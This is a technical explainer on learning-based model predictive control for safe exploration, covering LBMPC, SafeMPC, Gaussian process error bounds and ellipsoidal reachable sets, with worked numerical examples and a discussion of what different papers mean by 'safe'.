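# Safe exploration with learning-based model predictive control, and its relation to simulation-based falsification

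## Predictive control, learned models and what counts as safe

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a physical system, such as a car or a chemical plant, by planning a few steps ahead. At every time step, a computer uses a model of the system to find a short sequence of inputs that keeps the system within given limits. It applies the first input, measures the system's new state, and plans again. In learning-based MPC, the model, the limits or the objective changes as measurements come in, so a controller built on a rough model can improve while it runs. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of conference sessions that joined machine learning to control theory, and lists MPC among the recurring themes.

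Improving a learned model requires data about behaviour the system has not yet shown, and the only way to get such data is to try the behaviour, which may wreck the system. Safe exploration means gathering informative data while satisfying the safety constraints throughout learning. MPC methods do this by taking only actions after which the system can still return to a region where a simple, trusted controller works. Falsification instead searches, usually in a simulator, for conditions under which a controller fails.

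### The system, and why trying things out is dangerous

Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, write the system as

x(t+1) = h(x(t), u(t)) + g(x(t), u(t)).

The state x is the list of numbers that describes the system at time t; for a pendulum, these are its angle and angular velocity. The input u is what the controller sets, such as a motor torque. The function h is the part of the dynamics the engineer knows in advance, typically a physics model with idealised or slightly wrong parameters, and g is the difference between the true dynamics and h. In this formulation, g is unknown but fixed. No random disturbances act on the system, and noise enters only through the measurements used to learn g.

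At every step, the state must stay in a region X and the input in a region U. Both regions have flat sides, so a list of linear inequalities describes each one. On a motorway, X could be the lane and U the physical limits on acceleration and steering.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program improves a controller by trying actions and recording how well they work. It usually explores by trying more or less everything, which is harmless in a video game but dangerous with a real car. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) argue in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* that random exploratory actions almost certainly lead to a crash, so a learning algorithm must consider whether the car can recover from an action before trying it.

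Being able to recover is a stricter requirement than staying out of forbidden states. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a barrier 30 metres ahead, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 metres per second every second. It needs 40 metres to stop, so it will hit the barrier however hard it brakes, even though it has not yet violated any constraint. The mistake was an earlier action that also violated no constraint at the time. Schoellig and colleagues make the general point that some states satisfy the constraints now but leave no way to avoid a later violation, so safety is a property of sets of states that the system can stay in forever. Exploration makes the problem harder because the braking distance depends on g, which is not known until the exploration is done.

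### How MPC plans, and where a finite plan runs out

One cycle of MPC goes like this:

1. Measure the current state.
2. Choose T inputs, one for each of the next T steps, that minimise a cost. The model predicts the state after each input, and every predicted state must lie in X and every input in U. The number T is the horizon.
3. Apply the first input only.
4. Drop the rest of the sequence, move the horizon forward by one step and start again.

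The controller computes T inputs but uses only one because the model is imperfect, and a fresh measurement at each step keeps prediction errors from accumulating in the real system. Errors still accumulate within a single plan, so when the model comes with error bounds, the prediction for each future step is a set of states, called the reachable set, and the constraints must hold for every state in it. A sequence of reachable sets is called a tube.

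The horizon has to be finite because the optimisation takes time and because predictions under uncertainty become less precise with every step. However, a plan can satisfy the constraints over a finite horizon and still lead to a state from which a violation is unavoidable. Suppose the car above plans one second ahead. The barrier is 30 metres away and the car covers at most 20 metres in that time, so the optimisation returns a plan that satisfies every constraint. Little more than a second later, no sequence of inputs satisfies the constraints, not even full braking. The optimisation problem has become infeasible, and MPC has no input to apply.

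The standard solution is a terminal constraint, which requires the last state of the plan to lie in a safe set. A safe set is a region of states from which a known backup controller can keep the system within its constraints forever. For the car and the barrier, the safe set could be the states in which the car is standing still, with a backup controller that keeps the brakes on. Koller and colleagues give the example of a simple linear controller that holds a car in a small region in the centre of its lane. With the terminal constraint, every plan must bring the car to a stop before the barrier, so a car that starts from a state with such a plan slows down in time.

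This limits the car's speed. The car cannot stop within one second from more than 5 metres per second, so a one-second horizon confines it to that speed even on an empty road. A four-second horizon allows 20 metres per second. How far the system may move from the safe set thus depends on how far ahead the controller can plan with confidence.

A terminal constraint also helps with recursive feasibility, which means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at the next step, and so at all later steps. Suppose the model is exact and the current plan ends in the safe set after T steps. After the controller applies the first input, the remaining T − 1 inputs still lead into the safe set, and one step of the backup controller, added at the end, keeps the state there. These inputs form a complete plan of length T, so the planning problem has a solution at the next step, although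 the optimisation may find a better one.

The last step of the argument requires the backup controller to keep the state in the safe set once it is there. *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration* (Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, 2018) assumes this. A year later, Koller and colleagues relaxed the assumption, allowing the state to leave the safe set under the backup controller as long as it never leaves X. This is easier to satisfy, but the extended plan may then end outside the safe set, so recursive feasibility in the strict sense no longer follows. Nonlinear dynamics and cautious error bounds can also prevent it, since a predicted set can extend beyond the safe set when the true state would stay inside. Koller and colleagues settle for the weaker property that a safe input always exists, which is enough for safety. If the optimisation finds no new plan, the controller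 continues with the old one and switches to the backup controller at its end.

All of this assumes that someone supplies the safe set and the backup controller. Koller and colleagues concede that a suitable pair is hard to find for general systems. It is easier near a familiar operating point because, as Berkenkamp and colleagues observe, most physics models are accurate there and get worse farther away. An engineer can therefore design the backup controller using h alone and trust it in a small region.

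### Learning the unknown part with a Gaussian process

The planner needs a best estimate of the remaining term, g, and a bound on that estimate's error. Most of the theory gets both from a Gaussian process (GP), a statistical model of an unknown function that gives a mean prediction and an uncertainty at every input.

A GP starts from a kernel k(z, z′), a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs z and z′ go together. Here z stands for a state and an input taken jointly, z = (x, u). A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−s²/2l²), where s is the distance between the two points and l is a length scale. It equals 1 when the points coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The data are the differences y between the measured next states and what h predicted for them. After n measurements at z₁, …, zₙ, the mean and variance of the prediction at a new point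 z are

μ(z) = k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − k(z)ᵀ (K + λ²I)⁻¹ k(z).

K is the n × n matrix of kernel values between the measured points, k(z) is the vector of kernel values between z and the measured points, I is the identity matrix and λ² is the variance of the measurement noise. If the state has several components, each has its own GP.

One measurement shows what the formulas do. Let the kernel be 1 at each point and 0.8 between the measured point and the point of interest (with the squared exponential kernel, they lie about two thirds of a length scale apart). Let the noise variance be 0.01 and the observed difference 0.5. Then K + λ²I is the single number 1.01, and

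μ = 0.8 × 0.5 / 1.01 = 0.396

σ² = 1 − 0.8² / 1.01 = 0.366, so σ = 0.605.

The prediction is slightly closer to zero than the observation because the GP starts from the assumption that h is right. Multiplying σ by a confidence scaling β gives an error bound. With β = 2 the interval is 0.396 ± 1.21, or roughly −0.81 to 1.61. This interval is wide because the single nearby measurement has reduced the standard deviation only from 1 to 0.605.

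A controller has to explore because data from familiar states, however plentiful, cannot replace measurements at unfamiliar ones. In the same example, measuring the original point another thousand times would reduce the standard deviation at the new point only from 0.605 to 0.600, while a single measurement at the new point would reduce it to about 0.099.

### How large the error bound has to be

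The factor β = 2 comes from the rule that a Gaussian variable lies within two standard deviations of its mean about 95% of the time. That probability would apply at a single point if g had been drawn at random from the GP. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021) stress in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* that the true dynamics are one fixed function and the randomness lies in the noisy data, so robust control needs a frequentist bound, which covers this fixed function with high probability. For a safety proof, the bound must also hold at all inputs at once, since the planner may pick any of them.

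No such bound exists for arbitrary functions. If g could jump without warning between two measured points, the measurements would tell nothing about the gap. Koller and colleagues therefore assume that g is smooth in a sense fixed by the kernel, and take over a bound from Berkenkamp and colleagues. With probability at least 1 − δ, at all states and inputs,

|μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ β σ(z), where β = B + 4λ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)).

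Each symbol carries an assumption or a choice.

Weighted sums of kernel bumps, g(z) = α₁k(z, z₁) + α₂k(z, z₂) + …, form a reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). Each function in this space has a norm, a number that is larger the more sharply the function varies relative to the kernel. The RKHS norm bound B limits the complexity of g by capping its norm. *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits* (Chowdhury and Gopalan, 2017) gives an inequality that limits how much g can change between two points. If the kernel value between the points is 0.8, g can change by at most √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) × B, or about 0.63B. The engineer has to supply B, and the data do not reveal it directly.

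λ is the scale of the measurement noise, which must be sub-Gaussian: its tails may be no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation λ. Noise that always stays between −λ and λ qualifies.

δ is the probability of failure that the user accepts. It sits inside a logarithm, and extra confidence is cheap for that reason. Going from δ = 0.05 to δ = 0.0005 adds only 4.6 under the root.

γ is the information capacity, also known as the maximum information gain. It is the largest amount of information, in the sense of mutual information, that n measurements could yield about g if one placed them as informatively as possible. A kernel that allows wigglier functions has a larger γ, because there is more to find out. *Efficient kernelized bandit algorithms via exploration distributions* (2025) describes it as the effective dimension of the kernel, and its value depends on the regularisation,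 which in the formulas above is the noise variance. For one measurement with kernel value 1 and noise variance 0.01, γ is ½ ln(1 + 1/0.01) = 2.31. For many measurements the exact value is hard to compute (the problem is NP-hard in general), though a greedy procedure approximates it with a known error.

β increases with γ, which grows as data accumulate. For the squared exponential kernel in d dimensions, γ grows only as (ln n)^(d+1), so in well-measured regions σ falls faster than β grows and the interval still narrows.

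In the worked example, with B = 1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives β = 1 + 0.4 × √(2.31 + 1 + 3.00) = 2.00. The interval of ±1.21 therefore seems to match the theory exactly.

However, the theorem behind the formula does not support it when λ is small. The theorem comes from Chowdhury and Gopalan, whose factor is B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))), where R is the noise scale. They proved it for a posterior that adds 1 + 2/T to the diagonal of K, where T is the number of rounds. SafeMPC, the algorithm of Koller and colleagues, adds the noise variance λ² instead. Rescaling the kernel carries the theorem over, but the factor in front of the root becomes √2 rather than 4λ. The SafeMPC formula is therefore more cautious than the rescaled theorem when λ is above about 0.35, and too optimistic for the theorem to support when λ is smaller. The idea of the bound still holds, but with λ = 0.1, as in the example,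 β should be about 4.55 and the interval about ±2.75.

In experiments the question rarely comes up, because researchers commonly find the theoretical β too conservative and set it to a constant such as 2. Fiedler and colleagues point out that the guarantee then no longer holds.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Papers on safe learning use the word for at least three different properties, and they are far apart.

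The weakest version limits an expected cost. It is often used in reinforcement learning, where it is called a constrained Markov decision process. Each violation incurs a cost c, and the total cost of a run, averaged over all possible runs, must not exceed a budget d. Suppose every step outside the constraints costs 1 and the budget is 1. A controller that completes 99 runs without a violation and spends 100 steps outside the constraints in the hundredth averages a cost of 1 per run, which is within budget. Koller and colleagues object that a limit on the average allows arbitrarily large and frequent violations. An average may be the right measure for wear on a gearbox, but it is hard to defend for collisions.

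A chance constraint at each step is stricter. It requires the probability of a violation to be at most δ at each time t separately. This is the usual form in stochastic MPC, but it can be a very weak guarantee over a long run. If the risk is 1% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of completing 500 steps without a violation is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.66%. At ten steps per second, 500 steps is 50 seconds of driving. To have a 99% chance of avoiding a violation over those 500 steps, the risk per step would have to be about 0.002%.

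Assuming independence is a simplification. If the same 1% of runs contains all the violations, the other 99% have none. If no run contains more than one violation, a hundred steps at 1% each make a violation certain. The chance constraint permits all of these cases. Some MPC schemes, which Schoellig and colleagues also describe, tighten it into a joint constraint over the steps of one plan. But the controller makes a new plan at every step, so limiting the risk of each plan still does not limit the risk of the whole run.

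Koller and colleagues aim for the strictest version, δ-safety. A system is δ-safe under a controller π if

Pr[ for all t: x(t) ∈ X and π(x(t)) ∈ U ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The quantifier "for all t" is now inside the probability, so the requirement applies jointly to all constraints at all times, regardless of the length of the run.

The method can achieve δ-safety because it takes a single risk on the model, rather than a new risk at each step. A constant independent risk per step, however small, would eventually lead to failure. The system in this set-up is deterministic, so a plan that respects the error bounds can fail only if the bounds are wrong. With probability at least 1 − δ, the inequality |μ − g| ≤ βσ holds at all inputs together and throughout the learning, in which case every plan made with the bounds is safe. β must therefore be large enough for the bounds to hold jointly, and a factor chosen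 for single points, like the customary 2, does not deliver δ-safety.

The argument would not hold if disturbances were genuinely random. If a gust of any strength could hit the car at any step, hardly any region would be safe for ever under a backup controller. Koller and colleagues say they treat the dynamics as deterministic because it is difficult to find a safe set for systems with such disturbances.

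δ-safety does not measure how much a controller learns. If the backup controller and its safe set are sound, a system that starts in the safe set and runs the backup controller for ever is δ-safe for every δ, and it collects almost no data about g anywhere else.

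## Learning for performance only: MPC with a fixed linear safety model

If a controller checks its constraints without using its learned model, it needs no bound on that model's error. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) builds a scheme on this idea, which appeared in *Automatica* in 2013 under the name LBMPC. The controller predicts the outcome of each candidate input sequence with two models. The first is updated with data and affects only the cost. The second is linear, with an error bound the engineer sets in advance, and its predictions must satisfy the constraints.

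### Two predictions from one input sequence

The true system is

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + g(x(t), u(t)).

The known part of the dynamics is now linear, with matrices A and B (this B is not the RKHS norm bound). The unknown part g may be nonlinear, but its value must lie in a fixed, bounded set W for every state in X and every input in U. Such a W exists for any continuous g because X and U are bounded, but it is difficult to specify. Aswani and colleagues suggest choosing it using the errors that remain after fitting the linear model to data.

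Both predictions start at the measured state and use the same inputs u₀, …, u_{T−1}:

x̃ᵢ₊₁ = A x̃ᵢ + B uᵢ + O(x̃ᵢ, uᵢ)  (learned model, for the cost)

x̄ᵢ₊₁ = A x̄ᵢ + B uᵢ  (fixed model, for the constraints)

O is the current estimate of g. Aswani and colleagues call it an oracle, after the black boxes of theoretical computer science, because the safety proof does not depend on how it works. O can be a neural network or a set of corrections to A and B.

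The inputs have the form uᵢ = K x̄ᵢ + cᵢ. K is a fixed feedback matrix, and the optimisation chooses the cᵢ. The feedback shrinks any deviation from the plan by the factor A + BK at each step, while g adds a new error from W. After i steps the deviation lies in

Rᵢ = W ⊕ (A + BK)W ⊕ … ⊕ (A + BK)ⁱ⁻¹W,

where ⊕ adds every element of one set to every element of the other. Rᵢ is the width of the tube at step i, and the controller tightens the constraints by that width:

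x̄ᵢ ∈ X ⊖ Rᵢ,  uᵢ ∈ U ⊖ K Rᵢ,  (x̄_T, θ) ∈ Ω ⊖ (R_T × {0}).

X ⊖ Rᵢ contains the points that stay in X whichever element of Rᵢ one adds to them. (The preprint prints the state constraint with the index of R one lower, but its proof needs the version above.)

The last condition is the terminal constraint. Here θ is a resting point, and the backup controller uses the feedback K to steer the state towards it. The safe set Ω contains the pairs of state and resting point from which this controller satisfies all constraints forever, for any errors in W. The engineer computes Ω once, before the system runs. If W is too large, Ω is empty and the method cannot start.

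### Why a bad model cannot break the constraints

For example, suppose a system with one state follows x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + d(t), where |d| ≤ 0.1, and must keep |x| ≤ 1 and |u| ≤ 1. A feedback gain of K = −0.5 halves any deviation at each step, before the new disturbance is added. The tube radius is 0.1 after one step, 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15 after two and 0.175 after three, and it approaches 0.2. A three-step plan must therefore satisfy |x̄₁| ≤ 0.9, |x̄₂| ≤ 0.85 and |x̄₃| ≤ 0.825. For longer plans, the limit on the planned state approaches 0.8.

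Any point can be a resting point, since x does not change when u and d are zero. The safe set is all pairs (x, θ) with |x| ≤ 1 and |θ| ≤ 0.8. For instance, from x = 1 with θ = 0.8, the backup controller brings the state to at most 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 = 1.

Suppose a plan's predicted states are at their limits of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.825 for one, two and three steps ahead, and the worst possible error pushes the real state to 1.0 instead of 0.9. The feedback halves this deviation of 0.1 at each step, so the rest of the old plan leads to 0.85 + 0.05 = 0.9 and then to 0.825 + 0.025 = 0.85, which are the limits for one and two steps ahead. One step of the backup controller towards θ = 0.8 then gives 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.825, the limit for three steps ahead, so the planning problem still has a solution.

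The general proof is the same calculation with matrices, and it establishes recursive feasibility in the strict sense. The guarantee has no failure probability δ, so if W is correct, the constraints cannot be violated. It also covers random disturbances, such as gusts of wind, as long as W contains them.

This argument does not depend on the oracle, which affects only which of the permitted plans the controller chooses. Suppose the real error is a constant 0.02 and the goal is to hold the state at 0.5. Without learning, a controller that minimises only the distance to 0.5 brings the state to 0.52 at every step. With O = 0.02, it brings the state to 0.5. If the oracle is badly wrong and gives −0.5 when there is no drift, the controller pushes the state upwards to compensate. Control is then poor, but the constraint stops the plan at x̄₁ = 0.9, so the real state cannot exceed 1.

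To guarantee that the system settles at the target, Aswani and colleagues do require the oracle to be continuous and sufficiently small. To help with this, they construct an estimator that takes a weighted average of the model errors observed so far, with some extra weight on zero. If W is convex and contains zero, this average always stays in W.

### What the data cannot change

If the real disturbance in the example never exceeds 0.02, a tube built for that bound would grow only to 0.04, and a long plan could go up to 0.96. LBMPC keeps the limit at 0.8 however much data it collects. It does not use data to shrink the uncertainty or to enlarge the region in which the system may safely operate, which *Robust Model Predictive Control with Data-Driven Learning* (Bujarbaruah, 2022) names as the two main uses of data in robust MPC.

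Aswani and colleagues deliberately kept the learned model out of the constraints, to protect the system when that model is inaccurate. They also point out that centring the tube on the learned model could make it wider. In the example, g and O can each lie anywhere between −0.1 and 0.1, so they can differ by 0.2. A tube around the learned prediction would have to be twice as wide, and a long plan could go only up to 0.6. But this comparison assumes that nothing is known about the oracle's accuracy beyond the original bounds. A GP with a valid error bound provides that knowledge, which makes the argument for keeping the learned model out of the constraints much weaker.

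The scheme does not direct exploration either. Aswani and colleagues prove that its inputs converge to those of an MPC that knows the true dynamics, provided the data are rich enough, which for their estimator means that the measurements cover all of X and U ever more densely. They leave open how to plan trajectories that guarantee such coverage. Safety does not depend on the cost function, so one could safely add a reward for informative inputs, but the controller would still explore only within the limits fixed at the start.

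### Buildings, a quadrotor and a simulated jet engine

The Berkeley group tested LBMPC on real equipment early on, including in a single room with ordinary household heating and cooling. A regression used only the thermostat's temperature readings to estimate the heat from people, equipment and the sun, and the controller planned with that estimate. It saved up to 30% of the energy on warm days and up to 70% on cooler days. These savings are relative to the room's existing thermostat control, not to an MPC without learning, so it is unclear how much of them came from learning. A variant of LBMPC for equipment that switches between modes saved an average of 1.5 MWh a day in a seven-floor university building.

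The quadrotor experiments provide more evidence about safety. *Learning-based model predictive control on a quadrotor* (Bouffard, Aswani and Tomlin, 2012) describes the implementation, which ran in real time on board the helicopter. An extended Kalman filter, a standard recursive estimator, corrected the entries of A and B during flight. Aswani and colleagues report less overshoot and faster settling than with linear MPC. The controller also coped with the ground effect, which normally makes flight close to the ground difficult, and the helicopter caught ping-pong balls that a person threw to it. In some flights the researchers deliberately made the filter unstable so that it would learn the wrong corrections, and the controller still prevented crashes into the ground. These flights test the central claim directly, but the paper does not give the number of flights, so they demonstrate the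 protection without providing an estimate of how often it works.

Aswani and colleagues also simulated the compressor of a jet engine, where an oscillation of the air flow called surge can cause damage. The controller planned 100 steps of 0.01 seconds. LBMPC reached the operating point faster than linear MPC and did as well as nonlinear MPC, which requires the engineer to supply the nonlinear equations. LBMPC took 0.9 seconds to compute each step, compared with 0.3 for linear MPC and 0.4 for nonlinear MPC. That is 90 times the sampling interval and far too slow for a real engine, at least with their MATLAB code. *Practical Comparison of Optimization Algorithms for Learning-Based MPC with Linear Models* (Aswani, Bouffard and colleagues, 2014) later compared solvers for the case where the learned model is also linear.

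To choose W for the compressor, Aswani and colleagues bounded the linearisation error using the true nonlinear equations and added a "subjectively-chosen" safety margin. The safety guarantee in this simulation therefore required those equations, although the performance did not. This weakens one advantage they claim for LBMPC, that the engineer need not model the nonlinearities.

### One bound for every state

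A single set W has to cover the worst error anywhere in X and U. For a linear model with uncertain coefficients, Schoellig and colleagues describe a common way to obtain W, which is to add the external disturbances to the largest effect that the coefficient errors can have over all permitted states and inputs. If the coefficient of x may be off by up to 0.05 and |x| ≤ 1, the resulting error is at most 0.05|x|, which is zero at the origin, but the single bound is 0.05 everywhere.

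Suppose the error in the earlier example is at most 0.02 for x ≥ 0 but can reach 0.1 for x < 0. The uniform bound must then be 0.1, so a long plan has to stay 0.2 away from both limits, although 0.04 would be enough near the upper one.

The bound can also be too small. Suppose the engineer has data only from x ≥ 0 and sets the bound to 0.02 because the data contain no larger error. The controller may then plan a next state of −0.98. If the real error there is −0.1, the state ends up at −1.08, outside the constraints. The proof is still correct, but its assumption is false in a region without data. More data from x ≥ 0 would make the bound look better supported without correcting it.

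Maiworm, Limon and Findeisen (2019), in *Online learning-based Model Predictive Control with Gaussian Process Models and Stability Guarantees*, replace the two-model scheme with a GP that learns during operation and makes the predictions for both the cost and the constraints. They prove input-to-state stability, which means that the distance from the target stays below the sum of a term that fades with time and a term that grows with the largest prediction error.

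A noisy measurement may make the model worse and disrupt such a controller. Maiworm and colleagues therefore consider a new data point only if the GP predicted it badly or with high uncertainty. The controller then solves the planning problem again with the point included, and accepts the point only if the optimal cost does not rise.

In the experiments, the controller had to move a concentration in a simulated chemical reactor from 0.6 to 0.439 mol/l, with 50 runs for each of three initial data sets. Updating the GP online gave better control than leaving it fixed when the initial data came only from around the start or only from around the target. When the data came from both places, updating made almost no difference. Without the cost test, some runs had not converged by the end of the simulation, even when there were no artificial outliers. Other runs did better without it, because the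 test also rejects useful data.

In this approach, the GP improves the prediction, but its local uncertainty does not set the safety margin. The approach still relies on one bound, μ, for the prediction error at all times, and the theorem requires μ to be sufficiently small. For hard output limits, the guarantee covers only starting states in a region where those limits never become active. Maiworm and colleagues acknowledge that this region generally has to be estimated through simulation.

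*Learning-based robust model predictive control with state-dependent uncertainty* (Soloperto, Müller, Trimpe and Allgöwer, 2018) had already used that uncertainty. As Maiworm and colleagues describe it, this tube-based MPC derives the error sets from the GP's variance and tightens the state and input constraints accordingly. In the example with the uneven error, an accurate bound of this kind would let a plan that stays above zero go up to 0.96, while a plan through negative states would keep a wider margin. Where there are no data, the variance is large, so the tube widens.

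However, the guarantee now depends on what the controller has learned. The error sets hold only with a certain probability, and so does the stability result. The calculation is also harder because the width of the tube depends on the states the plan passes through, so the controller can no longer compute all the margins in advance. Koller and colleagues face the same difficulty with nonlinear models, where they propagate ellipsoids through the GP.

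## SafeMPC: exploring only where a return path exists

SafeMPC, which Koller and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses the learned model in the constraints as well as in the cost. It applies an input only if a return trajectory exists afterward. A return trajectory is a planned sequence of inputs that, for every g within the GP's error bounds, brings the system back to the safe set without violating a constraint. To check this, the controller computes an ellipsoidal reachable set for each step of the plan. These sets are larger where the GP is less certain.

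### Predicting one step with an ellipsoid

An ellipsoid is the counterpart of an ellipse in any number of dimensions:

E(p, Q) = { x : (x − p)ᵀ Q⁻¹ (x − p) ≤ 1 }.

The vector p is the ellipsoid's centre, and the matrix Q sets its shape. If Q is diagonal, the square roots of its diagonal entries are the half-widths along the axes. For a system with one state, the ellipsoid is an interval of radius √Q.

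Suppose the current state is somewhere in E(p, Q) and the controller applies the input u. The exact set of possible next states is hard to compute because h may be nonlinear and g is unknown. SafeMPC therefore encloses it in a larger ellipsoid:

1. Replace h by its linear approximation at the centre, h(p, u) + A(x − p), where A contains the partial derivatives of h with respect to the state.
2. Replace g by the GP's mean at the centre, μ(p, u). The approximate next states then form an ellipsoid with centre h(p, u) + μ(p, u) and shape AQAᵀ.
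3. Bound the error of these two replacements. For each component of the state, it is at most b = βσ(p, u) + (L∇h/2) l² + L_g l.
4. Enclose these errors in a second ellipsoid, add it to the one from step 2, and enclose the sum in a third.

The term βσ(p, u) covers the error of the GP's mean at the centre. The other two terms arise because the true state may be up to l = √λmax(Q) from the centre, where λmax(Q) is the largest eigenvalue of Q. Both use Lipschitz constants; a function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never changes by more than L times the change in its input. L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g, so g can differ from its value at the centre by at most L_g l. L∇h is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient of h and limits how far h can curve away from its linear approximation.

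The errors in step 3 form a box whose half-widths are the values of b for the m components of the state. The ellipsoid with shape Q_b = m · diag(b²) contains this box and touches its corners. Adding two ellipsoids does not generally give an ellipsoid, but the one with shape

Q⁺ = (1 + 1/c) AQAᵀ + (1 + c) Q_b, where c = √(tr(AQAᵀ) / tr(Q_b)),

always contains the sum. Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and this choice of c makes tr(Q⁺) as small as possible. (Koller and colleagues describe l as the largest eigenvalue of Q⁻¹ and give the box enclosure as √m · diag(b). Taken literally, neither expression is correct.)

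With this construction, the controller needs the GP's prediction only at the centre, however large the ellipsoid is, but the predicted ellipsoid is wider than the set of possible next states. Suppose an ellipse has half-widths of 0.2 and 0.1, A leaves its shape unchanged, and b is 0.05 for both components. The possible next states then extend at most 0.25 and 0.15 from the centre along the two axes. The formula gives half-widths of 0.272 and 0.175, so the enclosures alone make the prediction 9% and 17% wider in a single step. The widening increases with the number of states, because the ellipsoid around the box is √m times as wide as the box.

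In their review *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control*, Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues (2025) consider the propagation overly conservative, partly because of this extra width. The other reason is that the formula uses a single Lipschitz constant, which treats the whole region as if it were as steep as its steepest point.

In 2019, Koller and colleagues added a variant that also linearises the GP's mean. If A_μ contains the partial derivatives of μ with respect to the state, the shape in step 2 becomes (A + A_μ)Q(A + A_μ)ᵀ, and the error bound in step 3 becomes

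β(σ(p, u) + L_σ l) + ((L∇h + L∇μ)/2) l².

L_g, a constant of an unknown function, no longer appears. The new constants describe σ and the gradient of μ. The computer has formulas for both, so it can search for their largest values. The new constants change whenever the GP receives new data.

Koller and colleagues expect this variant to give smaller ellipsoids in many applications, but it can also give larger ones, because σ rises steeply near a measured point. For example, the standard deviation of a GP with a squared exponential kernel of length scale 1, a single measurement and a noise variance of 0.01 rises by up to 0.88 per unit of distance, so βL_σ is about 1.76 when β = 2. If the RKHS norm bound B is 1, the slope of g cannot exceed 1, so the original formula would add less.

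### Why the plan includes feedback

To predict several steps, the controller repeats the calculation, using each ellipsoid as the starting set for the next. The first set, R₀, is a single point because Koller and colleagues assume that the current state is known exactly, even though the GP is trained on noisy measurements. If the state is known only roughly, R₀ can be a set that contains it, which makes the whole tube wider.

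If a plan is just a list of inputs, the tube can grow quickly, since the calculation ignores that the controller will be able to correct deviations later. Like LBMPC, SafeMPC therefore plans with feedback:

uᵢ(x) = K(x − pᵢ) + kᵢ,

where pᵢ is the centre of the i-th ellipsoid. The optimisation chooses kᵢ, the input for a state exactly at the centre. K is again the feedback matrix. In the formula for the next ellipsoid, A + BK replaces A, where B contains the partial derivatives of h with respect to the input. The distance l now also has to include how far the input varies, since g depends on the input as well.

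For example, suppose a system has one state, with h = x + u, L_g = 0.2 and βσ = 0.05 at every step. Because h is linear, L∇h is zero. Without feedback, each radius is 1.2 times the previous one plus 0.05. With K = −0.5, the linear part halves the deviation. A state at distance r from the centre changes the input by 0.5r, so l is √(1 + 0.25) r = 1.118r and the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.5 + 0.2 × 1.118 = 0.724.

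| Step | Radius without feedback | Radius with K = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.110 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.182 | 0.112 |
| 4 | 0.268 | 0.131 |

Let the safe set be |x| ≤ 0.3. A four-step plan must end with its whole interval in this set, so the centre of the last interval can be at most 0.032 from the origin without feedback and 0.169 with it. At five steps, the interval's radius without feedback is 0.372, so no plan satisfies the terminal constraint, even from the origin. With feedback, the radius never exceeds 0.181, however long the plan is.

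Feedback uses up part of the input range. Before the fourth input, the state may be up to 0.112 away from the centre, so the feedback may add or subtract up to 0.056. k₃ must therefore stay at least 0.056 from the input limits.

Koller and colleagues choose K in advance. They found that optimising it together with the kᵢ was difficult, both numerically and in computing time.

### The planning problem and its fallback

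At every time step, SafeMPC tries to solve the following problem for the current state x(t):

minimise J(R₀, …, R_T) over k₀, …, k_{T−1}

subject to

- R₀ = {x(t)}, with each Rᵢ₊₁ computed from Rᵢ and uᵢ as above
- Rᵢ ⊂ X for i = 1, …, T − 1
- uᵢ(Rᵢ) ⊂ U for i = 0, …, T − 1
- R_T ⊂ X_safe.

J can be any cost, and X_safe is the safe set. All the sets on the right have flat sides, so each condition reduces to a few inequalities. An ellipsoid E(p, Q) lies on the permitted side of the boundary aᵀx ≤ s exactly when

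aᵀp + √(aᵀQa) ≤ s.

The square root is how far the ellipsoid extends from its centre towards the boundary. In the one-state example, the condition for the upper end of the safe set is centre + radius ≤ 0.3.

The problem may have no solution, or the solver may fail to find one, since the constraints are nonlinear. SafeMPC therefore always keeps a plan in reserve:

1. Start in the safe set, with a plan that consists of T copies of the backup controller.
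2. Measure the state and try to solve the planning problem.
3. If this gives a solution, make it the current plan. Otherwise, drop the entry of the current plan that the controller has already applied and add the backup controller at the end.
4. Apply the first entry of the current plan.
5. Add the measured transition to the GP's data and go back to step 2.

Suppose T = 3 and the controller finds the plan (u₀, u₁, u₂) at time 10. It applies u₀. If it finds no new plan at time 11, it shifts the old one to (u₁, u₂, backup) and applies u₁. If it finds none at time 12 either, it applies u₂, which brings the state into the safe set at time 13. The backup controller then runs until the optimisation succeeds again. A failed optimisation can therefore slow learning or worsen task performance, but it does not make the system unsafe.

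SafeMPC does not enlarge the safe set that the engineer supplies. In his thesis *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, Berkenkamp (2019) points out that another learning method can provide a safe set, using a Lyapunov function. This function is a measure of distance from the target that falls at every step under a stabilising controller. If the GP's error bounds guarantee that the function falls everywhere in the region where its value is at most c, the state cannot leave that region under that controller. Any flat-sided region inside it can then serve as the safe set. But the method must check a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state components.

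### Why the system stays safe

By the theorem, a system that starts in the safe set is δ-safe under this algorithm. With probability at least 1 − δ, the GP's error bounds hold throughout, so the true state always lies in the predicted ellipsoids. If the bounds hold, it follows by induction that at every time step the system would stay within its constraints for ever if it followed the current plan to its end and then ran the backup controller.

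The state starts in the safe set, where the backup controller is safe by assumption. If the optimisation finds no plan, the backup controller runs. If the optimisation finds a plan, every ellipsoid lies in X, every input lies in U, and the last ellipsoid lies in the safe set, where the backup controller can take over.

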